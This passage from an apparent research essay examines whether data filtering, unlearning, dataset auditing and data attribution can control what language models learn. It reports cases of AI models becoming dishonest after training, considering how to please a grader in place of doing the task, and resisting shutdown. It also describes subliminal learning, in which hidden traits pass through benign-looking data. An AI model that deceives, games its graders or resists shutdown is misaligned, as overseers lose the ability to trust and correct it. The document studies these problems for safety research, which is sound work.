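At the larger size, suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, with little effect on general ability but some loss of ability in biology. Token filtering was only about twice as hard to undo as document filtering, a much smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford found. Document filtering alone didn't become harder to undo as the models grew, whereas in the protein models it did.

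All of these amounts are tiny. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, and nobody could learn medicine from one book that size. So either the filtered model had kept much of its medical knowledge and could recover the rest from a little text, or its loss on medical papers mostly reflects familiarity with their style and vocabulary. The second explanation would help explain why recovery was much slower in O'Brien's account, where 3,000 times as much text still left the models well short of the unfiltered one. Those models had to answer questions about particular facts, which takes more than familiarity with a field's style and vocabulary.

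Suppression also made the models worse on medical papers and exam questions that the researchers hadn't used in the suppression process. Because suppression acts on the model's predictions wherever they come from, it could also weaken knowledge that the model learned from a missed document or inferred from scattered evidence, but only as far as its effects spread beyond the documents it uses.

### Missed documents, inference and guessing

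If a filtered model can still answer some questions about the unwanted subject, it may have learned the answers from a document the filter missed or inferred them from implicit evidence. Either could explain why Chen and colleagues' filtered model still scored 5.8 points above chance on the weapons questions.

Missed documents can matter even if a filter catches nearly everything. Suppose 100 documents state a fact and a filter catches each one with a probability of 98 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

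1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

If 1,000 documents state the fact, about 20 get through. A model might not learn a fact from one statement, but it could well learn it from 20.

Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and deleted some harmless ones. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, so missed text is probably a large part of why small models still have some of the knowledge after filtering. But the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge would remain if the filter missed nothing.

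Making the filter stricter doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. A lower threshold removes more of the documents the filter had missed, but it also removes more of the ordinary science that contains hints, so a drop in the model's score would fit both explanations. Comparing the weak and strong filters in *Deep Ignorance* has the same problem.

Some of the filtered models' remaining lead over chance may come from test-taking rather than from missed documents or inference. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology. They expected this to make the models even less accurate, but finetuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

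A score at chance is easier to interpret than one above it. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version of WMDP-Bio, so neither documents the filter missed nor inference from the remaining documents had given them a measurable ability to answer. That is good evidence about one subject and one fairly weak model. The protein models come closer to showing pure generalisation, because their filter should have missed very little, but predicting the effect of a mutation is quite different from working out a fact that someone might write down.

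The questions that a filtered model still answers correctly could help show how it knows the answers. It should do best on facts that many documents state if it learned them from documents the filter missed, and on facts that follow from neighbouring subjects if it inferred them. But facts that follow from general principles probably also appear in more documents, so this pattern alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

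### Why the trend with size isn't decisive

So far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this, as did Maiwald and colleagues, who also cite a study by Roland and colleagues with the same result for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. These findings are evidence against the idea that larger models are so much better at rebuilding missing knowledge that filtering quickly becomes ineffective. There are, however, several reasons not to extrapolate them to the largest models.

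One reason is that these studies compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. The gap can widen while the filtered model keeps getting better. To see how, suppose the part of the medical loss that training can reduce falls in proportion to C^(−α) for unfiltered models and C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is the amount of training computing and β is smaller than α. Measure C in multiples of a small run at which the two losses are equal. A filtered model trained with C then matches an unfiltered model trained with C₀ if

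C₀^(−α) = C^(−β), so C₀ = C^(β/α).

The compute slowdown is

C / C₀ = C^(1 − β/α),

which grows with C. Say β is half of α. At C = 10,000, filtering slows training down by a factor of 100, and the filtered model is as good as an unfiltered one trained with 100 times the computing of the small run. At C = 1,000,000 the slowdown is 1,000, so the filter looks ten times more effective. But the filtered model now matches an unfiltered one with 1,000 times the computing of the small run. If that is enough to be dangerous, the growing slowdown is little comfort. The protein models show the same pattern, since the filtered ones improved on viral mutations as they grew, just more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

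The models are also very small by current standards. Models of about this size struggled to combine even two known facts in the controlled tests of multi-hop reasoning, so they are unlikely to infer a missing fact from faint hints. The trend up to a few billion parameters may therefore mostly reflect how well models absorb what they read, and inference may become important only in larger models.

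The tests also give the models little chance to reason. They measure how well a model predicts text, or have it pick an answer directly. A large model that lacks a fact might be able to work it out over several pages of writing, and average loss on medical papers wouldn't reveal this.

Filters on much larger models, including OpenAI's, have so far seemed less effective, though the filters themselves may have been weaker. More recently, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered the training data for a new Kimi model, and Reuters reported this as an attempt to curb the model's hacking ability. O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's own benchmarks look weak.

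### Facts that follow from other facts

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. RMU, for example, trains the model so that its internal states for unwanted text move towards a random vector, while those for other text stay about the same. Such methods tend to be easy to undo, and even perfect deletion could fail if the model can deduce the deleted fact from other facts it still has.

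Suppose a model has unlearned that Anna was born in 1950 but retains the facts that she is two years older than Ben and that Ben was born in 1952. It can still infer her birth year from these, so preventing this would require deleting one of them too. If the model also retains the fact that Anna graduated in 1972 at the age of 22, it can infer the year from that as well, and that fact must also be deleted.

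In general, the deletions must include at least one premise from every derivation of the unwanted fact. If m derivations have no premises in common, developers must delete at least m other facts, all of them true and most of them probably harmless. The premises may also follow from other facts, such as Ben's age at his wedding, so the list of deletions can keep growing. Developers who remove documents have the same problem. Unlearning's only advantage here is that developers can first test which conclusions the finished model can still reach.

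### An experiment with planted facts

Researchers could plant invented facts in a pretraining corpus to test whether a model learned a fact from documents that the removal missed or inferred it from hints in other documents. Nobody else has written about these facts, so the researchers would control every statement of them and every hint. *Connecting the Dots* ran this kind of test using only hints, but during finetuning.

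Suppose they invent 1,000 facts, such as the properties of fictional materials. For each one they write 100 documents that state it and 400 that only hint at it. They then divide the facts at random into five groups of 200:

| What stays in the corpus | Statements per fact | Hints per fact | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 400 | How well the model learns without a filter |
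| Hints only | 0 | 400 | Inference |
| Missed statements only | 2 | 0 | Learning from missed documents |
| Missed statements and hints | 2 | 400 | Whether the two reinforce each other |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Guessing |

The researchers would replace whatever they remove with neutral documents that mention the same material but contain no evidence, so that every name appears equally often. All five groups can go into the same corpus, so one training run is enough to test them all. At 300 tokens per document, the planted text would come to 150 million tokens, or less than 0.03 percent of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model.

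After training, the researchers would ask one four-option question about each fact. The difference between the "hints only" and "neither" groups measures inference, and the difference between "missed statements only" and "neither" measures the effect of missed documents. With 200 facts in each group and scores near 25 percent, the standard error of such a difference is about

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 4.3 percentage points,

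so the test could detect an effect of 10 points but probably not one of 3.

The researchers would need to design the hints so that a reader who sees any one of them has no reason to suspect the fact, while an ideal reasoner who sees all 400 is nearly certain of it. The hints for some facts could all use the same format, like the distances to a hidden city, while the hints for others could vary in wording or be split between two premises. The researchers could also run a real filter on the planted documents to count the statements it misses, instead of assuming it misses two in 100. Repeating the experiment with larger models, with and without written reasoning, would show whether inference grows faster than learning from missed statements.

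An important disadvantage of invented facts is that nothing else in the corpus depends on them, whereas a real scientific fact is connected to thousands of documents that nobody would think of as hints. To test those connections, researchers could remove a real but harmless subject whose documents are reliably labelled, as virus entries are in the protein database. They would then remove neighbouring subjects one at a time and compare each resulting model with one trained after removing the same amount of unrelated text.

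## Can auditors predict from the data what a model will learn?

Researchers who plant facts in a corpus know what to ask the model afterwards, but developers don't have a list of questions to ask when training data changes how a model behaves. A side effect of training is a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data, such as a model becoming less honest after being trained on something unrelated to honesty. To predict a side effect, an auditor has to judge how the whole dataset will change a model's behaviour, and the dataset may contain no unwanted statement to look for.

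### A side effect in a released model

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The company left this training out of Opus 4.8.

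Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At a lower setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 didn't repeat the misbehaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown in the simulation, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of either change came from Anthropic's removal of the training.

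In hindsight, it makes sense that practice at haggling might make a model less honest. But an auditor who read the material beforehand could have argued just as plausibly that practice against scammers teaches a model to value honesty.

Anthropic refers to "training environments", which suggests reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards good results. In that case the model writes much of its own training text, and nobody can read that text in advance. Anthropic does review it during training. For Opus 4.8, tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers looked through the results. In about one training episode in 1,000, they found the model considering how to please a grader by doing something other than the intended task. This review can catch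 bad behaviour that appears during training, but a side effect may appear only in situations training doesn't include.

### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. One was the list of old bird names that made a model act as though it came from the 19th century. In another case, Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on code with security flaws, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as "emergent misalignment".

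*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 more datasets with surprising side effects. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and the University of California, Berkeley, chose eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the 19th century. An automated search then wrote, rewrote or selected small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, and kept those that made a small model more likely to show one of the behaviours.

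The researchers tested each dataset for a side effect by finetuning a model on it and asking the model 75 to 96 questions, most of which didn't mention the behaviour being tested. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The researchers counted the dataset as having a side effect if the average score was higher than chance variation in the original model's score could easily explain. Other language models rated many of the datasets as looking as natural as real finetuning data. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

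Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then acted as auditors. Each read examples from a dataset and picked the behaviour it would cause from a list of eight that included the intended one. All three missed the intended behaviour for 20 percent of the datasets. Three independent random guesses would all have missed it (7/8)³, or 67 percent, of the time, so the auditors could often predict the side effect. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to name four possible side effects without a list, and none of its guesses matched for 19 percent of the datasets. The 20 and 19 percent figures are slightly too high, because a dataset can cause several behaviours and an auditor that named an unintended one was marked wrong.

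The search was looking for datasets with unexpected effects, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary training data would surprise an auditor.

### How well people predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues also gave 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers. Each participant read a few datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. The organisers included one dataset that displayed its behaviour openly as an attention check, and excluded the four participants who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time.

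Random guessing among the eight options would be right 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent if each dataset had only one correct answer. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so they decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset caused. If a dataset causes k of the eight, a random guess is right with probability k/8. The 50 percent average therefore means that datasets caused about four of the behaviours on average.

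They also report the scores under the stricter rule that only the intended behaviour counts:

| | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 21 researchers | 63 percent | 21 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 percent | 57 percent |

Under the looser rule, an auditor can score well by always giving the same answer. In the study, 67 percent of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so somebody who always predicted this would have scored about 67 percent without reading the data, which is better than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour, which accounts for most of the difference between its scores under the two rules. Ye and colleagues suspect that finetuning on these datasets makes the model more willing to engage with questions about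 shutdown, which the original model often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. The stricter rule gives less credit for this default answer, but it marks some true predictions as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers under both rules, although larger models weren't always better auditors than smaller ones.

The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. They saw ten examples unless they asked for all 150 or so, which they did about a third of the time. A company could examine its own data far more carefully. The researchers were right more often when they said they were more certain.

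In other ways the task was easier than a real audit. The participants had a list of eight behaviours and knew that every dataset caused at least one of them, so they only had to identify which side effect a dataset had. A real auditor also has to judge whether a dataset has one at all, and to avoid false alarms. Suppose one dataset in 100 has a dangerous side effect, and an auditor flags 86 percent of the dangerous datasets but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Then only about 8 percent of the flagged datasets are dangerous. The flags might still help a developer decide which datasets to test first.

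### Do the effects carry over to other models?

Auditors can predict a dataset's effect from the data alone only if the effect is similar across models. Ye and colleagues had searched for their datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. To test whether the side effects carried over to other models, they finetuned five more Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For 72 percent of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. They conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data.

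Among the datasets whose effect the automated auditors had predicted, 84 percent produced it in all five models, compared with only 53 percent of those that all the auditors had missed. An auditor that relies on a text's meaning will tend to notice associations that most models share, and may miss an effect that depends on one model's peculiarities.

All of these datasets are small and synthetic, and the tests look only at single replies. The effects are often modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers repeated the training. In a real finetuning run, a few hundred such examples would be mixed with much other data, which might dilute the effect. But even a small effect can matter in a popular product. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans pointed out that if a billion people use ChatGPT every month, a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect a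 lot of them.

### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also pass on a trait when the meaning of its text is unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a "teacher" model that prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model finetuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass to a student in the same way, through data that looks benign. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens only if the teacher and student start from the same base model.

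Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If the teacher model has an unwanted trait that nobody has noticed, the student model may acquire it even if developers remove every document that mentions the trait.

A reader can't tell from the number sequences that the teacher likes owls, but the sequences differ slightly from the ones it would have written without that preference. Researchers first looked for where in the data this difference lies. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are linked to some animals inside the model, so making a number more probable also makes its linked animal more probable. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still transferred without the linked numbers. They traced the signal to the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different next tokens. This doesn't explain how the signal turns back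 into a preference for owls.

### The same push inside both models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with the kind of steering vector that also seems to link a new label to a known city. In their experiments, a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You love cats") gives the teacher its preference. They measured how this prompt changes the model's internal state h, averaged over many requests for numbers:

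v_teacher = average of [h(with the trait prompt) − h(with a neutral prompt)].

For the student they measured how finetuning on the teacher's numbers had changed the internal state, using a neutral prompt both times:

v_student = average of [h(after finetuning) − h(before finetuning)].

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

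To test whether the vector causes the effect, Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's internal states while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the researchers added the vector to a model without the prompt, students trained on that model's numbers did acquire the preference. Undoing a trained student's change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

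Adding a steering vector changes a model's output in many ways. Some changes have a meaning, such as more talk about cats, and a filter can remove the text that contains them. Others are quirks of that model, such as a slightly different choice of numbers, and these stay in the data. A student that starts from the same model can imitate the quirks by learning the same vector, which also makes it like cats. In a different model, the vector for liking cats produces different quirks, so a student built on that model doesn't learn the vector from the teacher's numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered the model OLMo with its own trait vectors, it got worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had generated with the same traits.

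This account predicts which traits will pass on. For 16 animals, the researchers added the vector to an untrained model and measured how often the model then named that animal as its favourite. In Qwen, this rate had a correlation of about 0.75 with how often a student trained on the numbers named the animal. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector had no effect on the untrained model, and the students didn't acquire the preference either. A developer who already suspects a trait in the teacher could use such a test to judge whether the trait is likely to pass on.

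The vector explains only part of the effect, which also depends on how the student is trained. Students acquired the preference when the researchers trained a small LoRA add-on, but not when they trained all of the weights. The students also needed an optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) that sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Another group has reported success with a simpler optimizer, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

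### How small leanings add up

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that effects similar to those seen with number sequences from a specially prompted teacher can also occur with ordinary datasets. The researchers trained models on subsets of existing preference datasets, chosen because their examples leaned slightly towards a particular trait. Some of the models took on a different persona, and some replied in a language that wasn't in the data.

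Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, explain how this could work. Take a system prompt s, a question p and an answer r. The theory assumes that the log-probability of the answer is roughly the product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the question with its answer:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The lists are long, with around 10,000 numbers each, but this is still a far simpler description than one that needs a separate probability for every combination of prompt, question and answer. A trait then corresponds to a direction v, the difference between φ for a prompt that asks for the trait and φ for no prompt. The leaning of training example i towards the trait is the amount by which that prompt raises the log-probability of its answer:

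aᵢ = log P(rᵢ | pᵢ, s) − log P(rᵢ | pᵢ) ≈ v · ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ).

Finetuning makes all the answers in the dataset more probable. If it does so mainly by changing the model's default φ, and leaves ψ almost alone, it pushes φ in the direction of the sum of all the ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). How far this push points towards the trait depends on

v · [ψ(p₁, r₁) + … + ψ(pₙ, rₙ)] ≈ a₁ + … + aₙ.

The model therefore moves towards the trait if the leanings add up to a positive number, even if each one is tiny. A thousand weak pieces of evidence for a fact can add up to strong evidence in the same way. Each aᵢ is a log-likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that a model with the trait wrote the answer. So one way to think of subliminal learning is that the data contains implicit evidence about its author, and the student becomes more like that author.

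A small calculation shows why reading samples doesn't help much. Suppose the average leaning is 0.02, so the trait prompt makes a typical answer about 2 percent more probable, and individual leanings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

| Examples | Expected total leaning | Typical random variation in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 200 |

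Random variation hides the leaning in a sample of 100 examples, even from an auditor who knows which trait to measure and can measure it exactly, but the leaning is obvious in 40,000 examples. Syla and Li also conclude that audits have to consider the combined effect of a dataset as well as its individual examples.

Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples, and the need to average out noise may be only part of the reason. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as an inverse problem, in which the student has to infer from the teacher's outputs the vector that shaped them. An error that is barely noticeable in a single training step can grow until it dominates the final result.

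The effects that Aden-Ali and colleagues found carried over between models with different architectures, unlike the preference for owls. The theory allows for this if different models represent questions and answers in similar ways, so that an example leans the same way in all of them. That seems more plausible for ordinary text than for number sequences, which carry the trait largely through the quirks of one model. If models do share these leanings, auditors can use one model to look for effects on another.

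### Forecasts before training

A developer who wants a forecast could simply ask a capable model what a dataset will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests this and three other approaches. Each forecast is about whether finetuning will cause a particular failure, given the training data, the model that will learn from it and the situation in which testers will examine that model. The four approaches are:

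- a frontier model makes the prediction directly
- the model that is about to be finetuned predicts its own behaviour
- the forecaster also sees what happened when weaker models trained on the same data
- a model finetuned for forecasting makes the prediction

Frontier models were not naturally good at predicting whether a given failure would happen at all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent on a different task, in which it only had to choose among eight behaviours and several answers were often correct. The forecasts still helped a language model remove problematic training data more accurately.

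The third approach requires somebody to train the weaker models first, so it doesn't predict from the data alone, but it may be a sensible compromise. Finetuning a small model takes little compute, and most of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in a model with 1.7 billion parameters also appeared in one about eight times as large. This check would miss effects that emerge only in very capable models and subliminal effects that need a shared base model.

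Other methods measure how the model's internal states respond to the data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits in these states and used movement along them to predict changes in behaviour. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that existing methods struggle with unintended biases, and developed a method for predicting which ones a model will pick up from seemingly benign data. Goodfire's accurate forecasts for preference data are also encouraging. The theory of small leanings suggests a similar check, in which auditors compute aᵢ for every example and add up the results. Checking for 1,000 unwanted traits would mean running the data through the model about 1,000 times, plus once without a prompt. A large total would be a reason to test for the trait, though not proof that the model will acquire it.

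A check of this kind can find only the traits on its list. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces a method, SALVE, meant to work without a list. It searches for a prompt that captures the hidden trait in a dataset. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the trait from preference data with subliminal effects, including effects that transfer between models. The researchers also ran it on random preference data for comparison. They had planted the traits on purpose, so a dataset with an unintended side effect will be a harder test.

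### How far a known trait will spread

Developers sometimes know that their data contains bad behaviour on one subject and want to predict how far it will spread to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) finetuned five models on answers that gave unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or that flattered users who asked about law or medicine. They then measured how often each model behaved the same way on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs.

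The rates followed a regular pattern. Let p_in be the share of bad answers on the training subject and p_out the share on another subject. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, for example, a model that gave bad answers to half of the medical questions would give them to about 31 percent of the questions on the other subject. At 90 percent on medicine, the rate on the other subject would be about 61 percent.

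For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different families fell near the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 94 percent of the variation for flattery and 67 percent for unsafe advice. Some predictions were much worse. In one case the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo but between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

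To use this method, a developer has to finetune the new model and measure its behaviour on the training subject. Finding the line also requires earlier models, and somebody has to choose which other subjects to test. The method can therefore predict how far a known behaviour will spread, but it can't reveal an unknown one. It could still save a lot of testing on later versions of a model.

The experiments also show that the outcome depends on the training method as well as the data. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so it spread the bad behaviour less only if it also learned less of it. Changing which layers were trained could change the line's slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With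 the last three, the model could learn to give the unsafe medical advice about as often while giving less unsafe advice on other subjects. Flattery spread equally easily in both cases. An auditor who has the complete dataset but doesn't know how the developer will train on it may therefore be unable to predict how large a side effect will be.

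## Can the knowledge be found after training?

After training, an auditor can study the finished model instead of predicting how a dataset and a training method will interact. One option is data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to something the model wrote. The other is a model audit, which examines the model itself. Data attribution can help explain a worrying answer, but only after someone has gotten the model to produce it.

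### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Training is partly random, so a single comparison can mislead. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test with a small model and only 1,024 passages of text. Measuring the effect of deleting 50 of the passages, one at a time, took 2,550 training runs, because the researchers repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds.

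Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They address a slightly different question: how would the answer change if this document counted slightly more? Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its loss on document z, and f(θ) the log-probability it gives to the answer. Assume that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the pushes from all the documents cancel out. If z then counts more by a small amount ε, the weights shift by Δθ until the pushes balance again:

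H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss on z changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by the gradient of f gives the change in the answer's log-probability per unit of ε:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

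Setting ε to 1/N estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z to a set of N documents.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables that describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this takes about 300 million numbers instead of 10¹⁶. They also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

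The search still requires computing a gradient for every candidate document. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining itself, according to Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Both teams therefore searched only a sample of the data, and may have missed documents more influential than any they found.

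The formula also doesn't quite measure what an auditor wants to know. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and several studies have found that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues interpret the scores as estimates of how a little more weight on z would change a model that is kept close to its current state. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training. If a model needs such a reorganisation to connect scattered hints, the scores may miss the hints' influence.

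### Five thousand equal shares

Suppose a model gives some conclusion a probability of 90 percent, but would give it only 1 percent if it had not been trained on 5,000 particular documents. *Connecting the Dots* used about that many documents to describe each hidden city. Together, the 5,000 documents raise the log odds of the conclusion by about 6.8 nats. If they contribute equally and additively, each adds about 0.00136 nats.

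| Documents deleted | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 90 percent |
| 1 | 89.99 percent |
| 10 | 89.9 percent |
| 500 | 82 percent |
| 2,500 | 23 percent |
| All 5,000 | 1 percent |

No single document stands out when these documents are ranked by score, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. Estimation errors can also make them hard to tell apart from unrelated documents. Suppose the auditor also scores 5 million unrelated documents, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001 nats. Then about 435,000 unrelated documents will by chance score higher than 0.00136 nats, the average score of a hint. The combined score of the 5,000 hints would still be obvious, at 6.8 nats with a typical error of 0.07, but the auditor would have to know which documents to add up.

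Overlap between documents makes single deletions even less informative. If any 1,000 of the hints would have been enough, deleting one has no effect. A conclusion that depends on two premises, each stated in only one document, is much easier to trace. Deleting either document removes the conclusion, so both should rank near the top.

### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues found something between these extremes. For the outputs they examined in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of training passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence. They scanned millions of passages, so the top 1 percent contains tens of thousands. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight outputs they plotted.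 They concluded that these outputs came from the combined influence of many examples.

Influence was also harder to recognise in larger models. In one output, an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with this output, such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. A filter for text about AI systems that resist shutdown might catch the scene with Hal but would be unlikely to catch the desert passage. Simple facts were easier to trace, since the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information at every model size.

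Ruis and colleagues compared facts with reasoning. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems for each model. Then they looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
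| 7 billion parameters | 55 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 percent | None |

For the maths problems, the researchers counted an answer as present even if its steps were split between documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. Such steps existed elsewhere in the sample for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, but the documents that contained them didn't rank highly. The documents that ranked highly included ones that demonstrated the method. For example, when the larger model calculated the slope of a line, documents with the formula or code for it appeared in the top 100 for all 20 problems. The same documents also tended to matter for different problems of the same type.

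If a model works out a hazardous answer in this way, attribution may identify the textbooks and code it learned to reason from, and few developers would want to delete those.

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Yet in the larger model, the top documents held a somewhat greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the result could be noise. For the problem with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question. The sample of 2.5 billion tokens may also have missed rare documents that strongly influenced reasoning, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

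A highly ranked document may not state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this for facts that their small models learned only when the corpus included the supporting sentences. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 19 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The model may have learned the facts partly from how common each name is, or the result may come from a flaw in the method, which adjusts the scores in favour of very short sentences.

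### More documents, worse rankings

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods perform when more documents support the same fact. They finetuned a Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. For a fact with N documents, they measured the share that appeared in the top N of a method's ranking. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for the TRAK method, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC.

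They traced the problem to two features of the standard score. It averages over every token in a document, although only a few carry the fact, and it gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, that token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99 percent confidence counts only a hundredth as much as it would without this factor. A model that has learned a fact will often predict it confidently, so the score often gives little weight to the tokens an auditor is looking for.

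Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its top ten tokens only. In one test, this raised the share of correct documents from 1 to 100 percent, even with 50 documents per fact. Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark, where they deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, the resulting drop in factual accuracy grew from 8 to 40 percent.

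These documents all taught their facts fairly directly, and a simple keyword search also found them well. Yu and colleagues leave to future work reasoning that draws on support scattered across several concepts. A document with only a faint hint may have no token that stands out, so choosing the top ten tokens won't help much.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that no attribution method was best at every task and that simpler baselines could compete. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claims about the data. An overseer who receives an attribution report from a developer should therefore ask what results other methods gave.

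### Testing groups of documents

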